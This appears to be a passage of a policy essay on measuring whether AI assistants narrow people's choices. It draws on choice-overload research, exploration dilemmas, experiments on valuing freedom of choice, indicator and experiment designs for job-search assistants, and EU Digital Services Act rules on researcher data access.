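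Later experiments often failed to find the effect, including a repeat of the jam study in a German supermarket. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The average effect was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.12).

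But the results varied more between experiments than chance would explain. People who knew the subject or already had clear preferences did better with more options. Published articles also reported more overload than unpublished ones, by about 0.27 standard deviations, which suggests that journals favoured the surprising result.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found a significant effect once it accounted for four conditions. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload* (McShane and Böckenholt, 2017) found that the effect also depended substantially on which outcome researchers measured. These findings are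 consistent with the average of zero, because an average can combine harm in some situations with benefit in others.

Across a wider range of outcomes, larger assortments seem to help slightly. *The effect of retail assortment size on perceptions, choice, and sales* (Sethuraman, Gázquez-Abad and Martínez-López, 2022) reviewed 177 studies and weighed benefits, such as satisfaction and sales, against harms, such as confusion. On average, a 1 per cent larger assortment increased net benefit by about 0.08 per cent. At that rate, doubling the number of products would increase it by about 6 per cent.

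Having one option seems worse than having several. *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* reports an experiment that offered people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises. Those offered 4 or 16 were more likely to do an exercise, and more satisfied with their decision, than those offered one.

A short list could therefore help Jill, who faces hundreds of unfamiliar occupations, more than it would help a jazz enthusiast looking for a record. This is a reason to show her fewer occupations at a time, but not to close any of them or to show everyone the same few. If an adviser gave each graduate a different list of five, all of them would avoid overload and the range of occupations they choose as a group could stay wide.

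### Losses that satisfied people don't notice

People's tastes change, and an option that is worthless to someone today may be valuable later. Suppose a diner rates a noodle bar at 10 and a pizzeria at 8. There is a 30 per cent chance that by next year the diner will rate the noodle bar at 4 and the pizzeria at 10. While both are open, the diner can expect a meal worth 10 next year. If the pizzeria closes, the expected value falls to

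0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

The pizzeria's closure doesn't affect the diner today, because they were going to the noodle bar anyway, but they lose the option of going there if they later want pizza. Scheibehenne and colleagues mention protection against misjudging one's future preferences as an argument for large assortments. The loss is smaller if the pizzeria is open but no longer recommended, because the diner can still go back if they remember it exists.

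Satisfaction is also weak evidence when preferences have adapted. If an assistant talked Jill out of engineering, a better test than her satisfaction would be whether she still preferred teaching after learning what the assistant had left out. Even then, a change of mind wouldn't prove that the assistant had misled her, because the new information could have persuaded her too.

Some options stay open only to people who practise them. Someone who has an assistant write all their letters in French may, after ten years, no longer be able to write one. At first only their exercised range narrows, but the option set narrows too once they can no longer choose to write unaided. Whether this matters depends on how likely they are to need the skill and how long it would take to relearn. For example, a doctor who could no longer make a diagnosis without software would need that skill during a power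 cut.

### What nobody discovers

A group can also miss out on a benefit that none of its members has had yet. Suppose ten people will eat out on five evenings. They know one restaurant, which gives each of them 7 points of enjoyment per meal. The town has ten more that nobody has tried. Each has a one in ten chance of being excellent, worth 10 points a meal, and is otherwise worth 4. An untried restaurant is worth 4.6 points on average, so anyone who follows a recommender to the known restaurant instead gains an average of 2.4 points that evening.

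If everyone follows the recommender, they each get 35 points over the five evenings, and nobody finds a better restaurant. Suppose instead that they each try a different new place on the first evening and tell each other how it was. The chance that at least one of these places is excellent is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one is, they all eat there for the other four evenings. Otherwise, they go back to the known restaurant. The table gives the average total for each person.

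| People who try somewhere new on the first evening | Total for each explorer | Total for each person who doesn't explore |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0 |
| One | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Nine | 40.0 | 42.4 |
| All ten | 40.4 | – |

Each person does better by sticking to the known restaurant, whatever the others do. Yet all ten can expect better results if everyone explores than if nobody does. A satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem, because people who followed the recommender would consistently report a 7 and could not miss a restaurant they had never visited.

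More variety helps only up to a point in this example. In a town of 100 such diners with plenty of untried restaurants, total enjoyment is highest if 38 of them explore on the first evening. With more explorers than that, the extra bad meals reduce total enjoyment by more than the extra chance of finding an excellent restaurant increases it.

Several mathematical models show a similar conflict between individual and collective gains from AI. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), each person benefits from adopting AI, but future AI models train on AI-written material and lose accuracy and variety. The harm depends on how badly these AI models deteriorate and how much reason people still have to do the task themselves. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), an AI system collects people's beliefs and passes a summary back to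 them. If it retrains quickly on beliefs it has influenced, the variety of information shrinks and a large population can fail to learn the truth.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which people's effort solves their own problems and can also add to shared knowledge. A programmer who works out why some code fails can fix it, and may also post the explanation where others will find it. Accurate AI advice can supply the fix, so the programmer makes less effort and posts fewer explanations. Shared knowledge then shrinks as old explanations go out of date, and the AI's advice, which draws on that knowledge, gets worse. If people cut their effort sharply enough, the society can become stuck with little shared knowledge.

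These results are theoretical, and they assume that people do the exploring. Go programs discovered new openings by playing against themselves, and human players then copied them. That works where a computer can simulate the outcome, but a town can't learn from a simulation how a new restaurant's food tastes. A recommender could instead send a few diners to each new restaurant and share what they report, which would spread the burden of exploring. If AI does draw scientists towards fewer topics, the loss would be of the same kind, because nobody would know what the neglected topics might have revealed.

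### Do people value choice for itself?

All the losses so far concern what people might get from other options. Some philosophers and economists think that having a choice is valuable even if it never leads to a better result. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the GATE research centre in Lyon, tested whether ordinary people agree.

They asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the health insurance plans of two fictional men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who both needed a minor operation. Each plan covered between one and three hospitals, with percentage ratings for staff and for comfort. Medical care was equally good at every hospital. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall. The table shows four of the comparisons. Participants not counted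 in the last two columns rated the plans equally good overall. Those not counted in the freedom column said that the men had the same freedom or that the smaller plan gave more.

| Larger plan | Smaller plan | Larger gives more freedom | Larger is better overall | Smaller is better overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same hospital plus another good one | One good hospital | 78.6% | 60.0% | 7.8% |
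| The same two plus a very bad one | Two good hospitals | 55.2% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| Three slightly worse hospitals | One very good hospital | 72.8% | 28.7% | 51.8% |
| Three much worse hospitals | One very good hospital | 68.5% | 15.9% | 72.5% |

Ferreira and colleagues counted an answer as evidence that a participant valued freedom for itself if the participant thought one plan was better and gave more freedom, but that its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. Under standard theory, a menu is only as good as its best option, so the plan could not be better. Of the participants who had a chance to give such an answer, 85 per cent did so at least once.

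That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants had about seven chances each, and someone who picked one of the three overall verdicts at random would have given such an answer at least once about 94 per cent of the time. The overall rate is more informative. People gave these answers in 48 per cent of the cases where they could have, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Few people seem to have answered carelessly, since only 2.5 per cent preferred a plan whose single hospital was clearly worse on both ratings.

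The share of people who chose the plan with more freedom was 56 per cent when the two plans' best hospitals were equally good, but 27 per cent when the plan with less freedom had the better hospital. Many people therefore value extra options, but most will not accept a worse hospital to get them.

Participants might have favoured larger plans because they didn't know what Mr Green would want. The researchers therefore looked at comparisons where this uncertainty could not explain the answer, mostly because the extra hospitals were worse on both ratings. The rate was still 40 per cent. But participants always answered the question about freedom before giving an overall verdict, which may have prompted them to take freedom into account. They were also judging other people's insurance, at no cost to themselves.

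In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used real money to study whether people value being the one who decides. One participant, the principal, could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to another participant, the agent, whose interests partly differed. The principal set the minimum effort they required from the agent to hand over the decisions. At that minimum, the principal should find keeping control and giving it up equally attractive.

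Whether the principal decided or delegated, the result was a gamble with known chances and payments. The researchers later offered principals the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked what each was worth. Suppose a principal valued the gamble from delegating at 11 francs and the gamble from deciding at 10. The principal had treated the two as equal when control was at stake, so keeping control must have been worth 1 franc. A large majority of participants valued keeping control in this way.

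The two experiments cover different things that AI could take away. An assistant that hides most insurance plans reduces a person's options, while one that buys a plan for them takes over the decision, even if it considers every plan. However, the principals were giving control to a person whose interests partly conflicted with theirs, and people might mind less about giving it to software they trust.

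### Three ways to weigh satisfaction against range

Suppose an AI restaurant guide becomes popular in a town. Average satisfaction rises by 10 per cent, from 6.0 to 6.6 out of 10. Collective range, measured as the effective number of restaurants, falls by 20 per cent, from 50 to 40. Whether the town is better off depends on how one combines the two figures.

A single score trades one off against the other. If *S* is satisfaction, *R* is range and *w* is the weight on satisfaction, one such score is

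score = S^w × R^(1 − w)

With equal weights, the score falls by 6.2 per cent. It starts to rise once the weight on satisfaction exceeds about 0.70, and at a weight of 0.8 it rises by 3.2 per cent. The result also depends on the unit used to measure range. When the same narrowing is measured as entropy, range falls by only 5.7 per cent, from 5.64 to 5.32 bits, and the score with equal weights rises by 1.8 per cent.

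The right weight depends on why range matters. If range matters only because it helps people find better restaurants or adapt when their tastes change, those benefits should eventually show up in how satisfied they are. A score that measured satisfaction over many years would count them twice if it also included range. If people also value choice for itself, range deserves some weight of its own. Surveys like the one by Ferreira and colleagues, whose participants compared individuals' insurance plans, could help set that weight for a person's own options. They may be less useful for a whole town's range, because someone who wants more options for themselves may not care how many restaurants the town uses.

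Another approach sets a minimum range that must be met however much satisfaction rises, much as London and Heidari set minimum levels for basic capabilities. The guide is acceptable if the minimum is an effective number of 30 restaurants, but fails if it is 45. A minimum prevents a series of attractive trades from gradually leaving the town with almost no choice. But this approach ignores any loss of range above the minimum, so if the minimum were 30, a fall from 50 to 31 would pass even if satisfaction barely rose.

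The minimum has to be a level rather than a rate of change, because a rule that lets range fall by up to 10 per cent a year would allow a 65 per cent fall over ten years. A town might also want to protect particular kinds of restaurant, for example if only one serves halal food.

The third approach is to report the two changes separately and leave the judgment to the reader. Ferreira and colleagues describe a formal version called the *intersection rule*, which ranks one menu above another only if it is better in both quality and number of options. Applied to satisfaction and range, the rule counts a guide that increases both as an improvement and one that reduces both as a loss, but it does not settle whether the restaurant guide is either.

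| Rule | Verdict on the restaurant guide |
|---|---|
| Single score, equal weights | Worse, by 6.2% |
| Single score, 0.8 on satisfaction | Better, by 3.2% |
| Minimum of 30 restaurants | Acceptable |
| Minimum of 45 restaurants | Unacceptable |
| Separate reporting | Satisfaction up 10%, range down 20%, no overall verdict |

Reporting the measures separately is the safest choice for a published statistic, because changing a weight or a unit can reverse the conclusion drawn from a single score. A council would still need a way to decide whether to promote the guide. Setting a minimum makes most sense where a loss would be hard to undo. Diners who stop visiting a restaurant for a month can return, but if the last cook who knows a regional cuisine retires without an apprentice, later diners may never be able to choose that cuisine.

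## How could an indicator tell narrowing from better choosing?

The effective number of restaurants in the restaurant guide's town may have fallen from 50 to 40 because diners found better places to eat, or because the guide stopped mentioning places they would have liked. The fall is 20 per cent in both cases, so to tell them apart, a statistics office, platform or research team has to look at more than what people chose.

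### Five readings for one domain

An indicator is easiest to build for one domain at a time, because choices in different domains, such as occupations and songs, can't sensibly be added together. For a job-search assistant, an office could take five measurements.

| Reading | In job search | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Options that exist | Occupations a person could actually enter | Vacancy registers, entry requirements, test applications |
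| Options shown | Occupations the assistant lists or names | The assistant's logs, or copies of its replies that users donate |
| Options considered | Occupations a person opens, asks about or thinks over | Clicks and questions in the logs, surveys |
| Options taken | Occupations a person applies for, and those they start work in | Application records, tax and employment records |
| Ease of leaving | Whether a person can switch assistants or search without one | Settings, timed tasks, trials that withdraw the assistant |

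Suppose the graduates of two towns all end up in the same eight occupations, although a hundred are open to them. In one town the assistant named only ten. In the other it named eighty, and the graduates looked into forty of them. The assistant's omissions could explain most of the narrowing in the first town. In the second, most of it must come from the graduates' own preferences, the assistant's advice or employers' rejections. Recording applications separately from job starts would help identify the rejections.

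The options people consider are the hardest to measure. A click on an occupation may be a mistake, and someone can rule out nursing without clicking on it. Researchers can survey people about which occupations they considered, but people forget the ones they dismissed quickly.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, has requested data that would link two of the readings for Google. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search, and how many stop after reading the AI summary.

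European law gives researchers something to test when they measure ease of leaving. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to offer at least one recommender that does not rely on profiling the user (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling.

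An alternative does little for people if they can't find it or if it gives useless results. An office could ask a random sample of people to find a suitable vacancy without the assistant, and record how many succeed and how long they take. This would measure something close to Côté's accessibility, the chance that someone who tries will succeed.

People who have switched profiling off can't serve as the baseline for everyone else, because they chose to switch and probably differ in other ways. They are also harder to track, because the EDPB guidelines advise platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiling option is on.

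### Setting a baseline

A better baseline is a *holdout group*, a randomly chosen set of people whom researchers keep off a system to estimate its effect on the others. The comparison shows the effect of giving one more person the assistant when most people already have it, but it misses the assistant's effects on people who never use it. If the assistant leads most of its users into teaching, holdouts who want to teach will face more competition, and some will turn to other work. The holdouts' range then widens, and the comparison exaggerates how much the assistant has narrowed choice. The comparison can also understate the narrowing. Employers might stop advertising unusual jobs because the assistant's users never apply for them, which would reduce the range of jobs open to both groups.

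Randomising whole towns captures more of this. In a *staggered rollout*, the assistant might reach ten towns each quarter until all forty have it. Researchers compare the towns that have it with those still waiting, so a local employer's decision to stop advertising a job counts as part of the effect. The estimate is less precise because there are only forty towns to compare, however many people live in them. It still misses effects that cross town boundaries, such as a national company changing how it recruits everywhere. The comparison ends when the last town gets the assistant, so it can't show effects that take ten years to appear. If the assistant launches in big cities first instead of in random order, differences between cities and small towns will distort the result.

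A third design temporarily withdraws the system from people who already use it, as Agarwal and Sen did when they hid Google's AI summaries for two weeks. This shows how well people manage without the system now and provides data on how easily they could leave it, but it is a poor guide to what they would have chosen if the system had never existed. People keep the tastes and habits they picked up from the system, though how long these last is unsettled, and options that have already disappeared, such as an employer's apprenticeship scheme, will not return during a short trial.

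### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A regional employment service gives a job-search assistant to 8,000 job seekers and withholds it from another 2,000 chosen at random. It compares each group's applications in the three months before the launch with those six months later. Of the 20 occupations, four are common, including primary teaching, and 16 are unusual, including civil engineering.

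Before the launch, half of all applications go to the four common occupations and half to the other 16, spread evenly within each set. It takes 1 bit to say which set an application belongs to, then 2 bits to identify one of four occupations or 4 bits to identify one of 16. The entropy is

H = 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 bits

so the collective range is 2⁴ = 16. The service also asks everyone how satisfied they are, out of 10, with their current or most recent job.

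| | Users, before | Users, after | Holdouts, before | Holdouts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to the four common occupations | 50% | 80% | 50% | 55% |
| Individual range | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Collective range | 16.0 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 14.9 |
| Job satisfaction | 6.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The assistant accounts for about 0.4 points of the 0.9-point rise in users' satisfaction. The holdouts' satisfaction rose by 0.5 without it, perhaps because the economy improved, and a simple before-and-after comparison would miss this. Each user applies for a wider variety of jobs than each holdout, but users as a group cover far fewer occupations.

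The holdouts' collective range also fell, by about 1. If the season explains that drop, the assistant reduced users' collective range by about 6. If employers dropped some unusual vacancies because of the assistant, the full reduction is closer to 7. Data from a similar region without the assistant would help decide between these explanations.

Even a perfect estimate would not show why users had moved away from the 16 unusual occupations, or whether some would have been happier still in work they never saw.

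### Showing the hidden options again

The service can test this by showing people the missing occupations again. It picks 2,000 of the assistant's users at random and, for a month, shows them all 20 occupations in a random order with descriptions of equal length. Another 2,000 users keep the usual display. The service then looks at each person's first application of the month. The table gives two possible results, which are also invented.

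| Applications to the 16 unusual occupations | If people take them up | If people decline |
|---|---|---|
| Usual display | 20% | 20% |
| All occupations shown | 40% | 22% |
| Holdouts | 45% | 45% |
| Share of the gap that closes | 80% | 8% |
| Collective range with all occupations shown | 13.7 | 9.2 |

Holdouts and users with the usual display differ by 25 percentage points. In the middle column, showing the occupations closes 20 points of that gap, so the assistant had been keeping people from jobs they were willing to apply for. In the last column, people see the alternatives and still don't want them, which is closer to selection. The rise from 20 to 22 per cent could be chance, because the margin of error for groups of this size is about 2.5 points.

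The random order matters because putting the 16 unusual occupations first could push people towards them, which would look like demand. It also helps to check whether people who applied go on to accept the jobs, and whether they keep looking at unusual occupations after the usual display returns.

It is harder to interpret why people decline an option than why they take one up. After six months with the assistant, Jill might turn down civil engineering because she has learned what the work involves, or because the assistant has talked her out of it. The service could run the same test on people in their first week with the assistant. If 40 per cent of newcomers' applications went to unusual occupations but only 22 per cent of experienced users' did, the assistant would seem to have changed what people wanted as well as what they saw. Someone would then have to examine the advice itself. People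 may also decline an occupation because they know employers will reject them, so the office needs a separate measure of the options that exist.

Taking up an option doesn't prove that hiding it did harm. If the people who saw all 20 occupations later reported satisfaction of 7.8, compared with 7.4 for other users, hiding the jobs would have lowered the other users' satisfaction. If they reported 7.0, the short list had been keeping users away from poor matches. The service would then face the same choice between satisfaction and range as the restaurant guide's town, but with a better idea of what caused the numbers.

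### Categories and small samples

How an office groups occupations can reverse its findings. Suppose one cohort of graduates splits evenly between primary teaching and engineering. After the assistant becomes available, the next cohort spreads across three kinds of teaching, and few enter engineering.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Primary teaching | 50% | 30% |
| Secondary teaching | 0% | 30% |
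| Nursery teaching | 0% | 30% |
| Engineering | 50% | 10% |
| Effective number, with four occupations | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Effective number, with teaching as one occupation | 2.0 | 1.4 |

An office that lists the teaching jobs separately would report that range had nearly doubled, while one that groups them would report that it had fallen by almost a third. Both calculations are correct. The International Labour Organization's standard classification has four levels, from 10 broad groups of occupations to 436 narrow ones, so an office could commit to it in advance and publish the result at every level. If range rises at the narrow levels but falls at the broad ones, as here, people are choosing among more versions of fewer kinds of work. But a fixed classification becomes outdated, and if new occupations are all classified as "other", the index will miss variety that people have gained.

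A small sample causes a less obvious error, because it misses rare options and so makes a population look less varied than it is. Suppose 8,000 users and 200 holdouts each choose one of 100 occupations, and every occupation is equally likely to be chosen in both groups. The true effective number is 100 for both. The standard formula would give about 99 for the users but only about 75 for the holdouts, because 200 choices will, by chance, fall unevenly across the occupations. The assistant would appear to have widened choice by a third when it had no effect.

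The simplest remedy is to compare equal numbers of users by averaging over many random draws of 200, much as Hao and colleagues compared equal numbers of scientific papers. The problem is worse for individual range, since someone who made two applications can't score above 2 however broad their interests are. An office should either compare people who made the same number of applications or follow people for longer.

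### When the measure becomes a target

Suppose a regulator requires the assistant's job listings to have an effective number of occupations of at least 10. Nine-tenths of the listings are for primary teaching and a tenth are for engineering, so the effective number is 1.4. If the company relabels the teaching jobs as nine equally common occupations, from "reception teacher" to "supply teacher", the effective number rises to 10, even though nobody sees a new kind of work.

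If the regulator supplied the categories, the company could fill the lower half of each list with random occupations that nobody wants. A target for the occupations people actually enter would be harder to meet this way, but it would give the company a reason to push people into jobs that don't suit them.

The re-exposure test is harder to fake, but a company that knew the date could still write dull descriptions of the hidden jobs so that people declined them. An outside body should therefore write the descriptions and choose when to run the test. Publishing several readings together also helps, because padding raises the variety of options shown but not of options taken, and pushing people into unsuitable jobs should lower satisfaction. Since the readings can be gamed, they are safer for monitoring than as targets for a company to maximise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warned against training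 systems on the satisfaction floor for a similar reason.

### Who can get the data

Companies hold most of the data on what people see and consider. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get it from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can request data that is already public on a service's interface. Those at research institutions can also apply to become "vetted researchers" and request non-public data, if they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge.

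The research must concern a systemic risk, such as a threat to non-discrimination, consumer protection, or freedom of expression and information. A narrower range of choices is not itself one of these risks. The law covers LinkedIn, but a researcher who wanted to study its job recommendations would probably have to argue that they discriminated or harmed consumers.

Access to non-public data has been slow. Applications opened in late October 2025. National regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by 16 September, according to the account in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) of a keynote given that day by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS.

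*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications. Their team wanted TikTok data to study how paid content had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. For example, the researchers had not justified the data and time periods they wanted, and had not proved they were eligible because some documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

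An indicator needs the same data every year, but Klinger, a researcher in political communication, points out that access expires after a fixed period. An office that wanted a ten-year series would have to keep reapplying.

The most useful data may already exist. Platforms constantly run *A/B tests*, in which they show different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users, and Bruns reports that researchers have asked for the results. If one group in a test did not get a new recommender, it would serve as a holdout group. Researchers probably can't use Article 40 to make a company run a new experiment, because the law concerns access to data, and a company can ask a regulator to amend a request if the data does not exist.

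AI assistants are only starting to come under these rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, giving OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it an open question whether the obligations cover chats that involve no web search. If they don't, researchers may be unable to get data on many of the conversations in which people like Jill ask what to do with their lives.

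Public data can also be hard to get. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission found X had broken the rules on researchers' access to such data, and attributed €40 million of the company's fine to those breaches.

Researchers can also get data without dealing directly with the companies. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes three routes that a British taskforce examined, and argues for developing all of them together. Researchers could scrape public web pages to find out which vacancies exist. People could donate their own data, including what an assistant showed them, though volunteers may not be typical. An independent intermediary could obtain data that only the platforms hold. Britain has created legal powers to set up researcher access, but these are for online safety research, which might not cover careers.

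### From principles to requirements

A law to protect people's agency would need rules that someone can check. Sturgeon and colleagues define agency broadly as a person's capacity to shape their own future deliberately by acting on their surroundings, and turn that definition into the six behaviours that HumanAgencyBench scores. But their test grades one reply at a time, so it can't detect an assistant that gives everyone in Jill's year the same recommendation, teaching.

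In *Balance Human Agency & AI Assistance*, Khoo, Ryan and colleagues start from widely accepted AI principles, which they consider too abstract to apply. They turn these into research questions for designers about the risks to how people choose, own what they create, work and learn. Such questions can guide system design, but a regulator can't use them to pass or fail a company.

The five readings could supply the missing thresholds. A rule might require that at least 80 per cent of a random sample of users can find the non-profiling option within two minutes, or that an outside body runs a re-exposure test every year and publishes the result. The numbers would be a political choice. A company that hid the option three menus deep would fail the first rule, even though it had technically offered an alternative.
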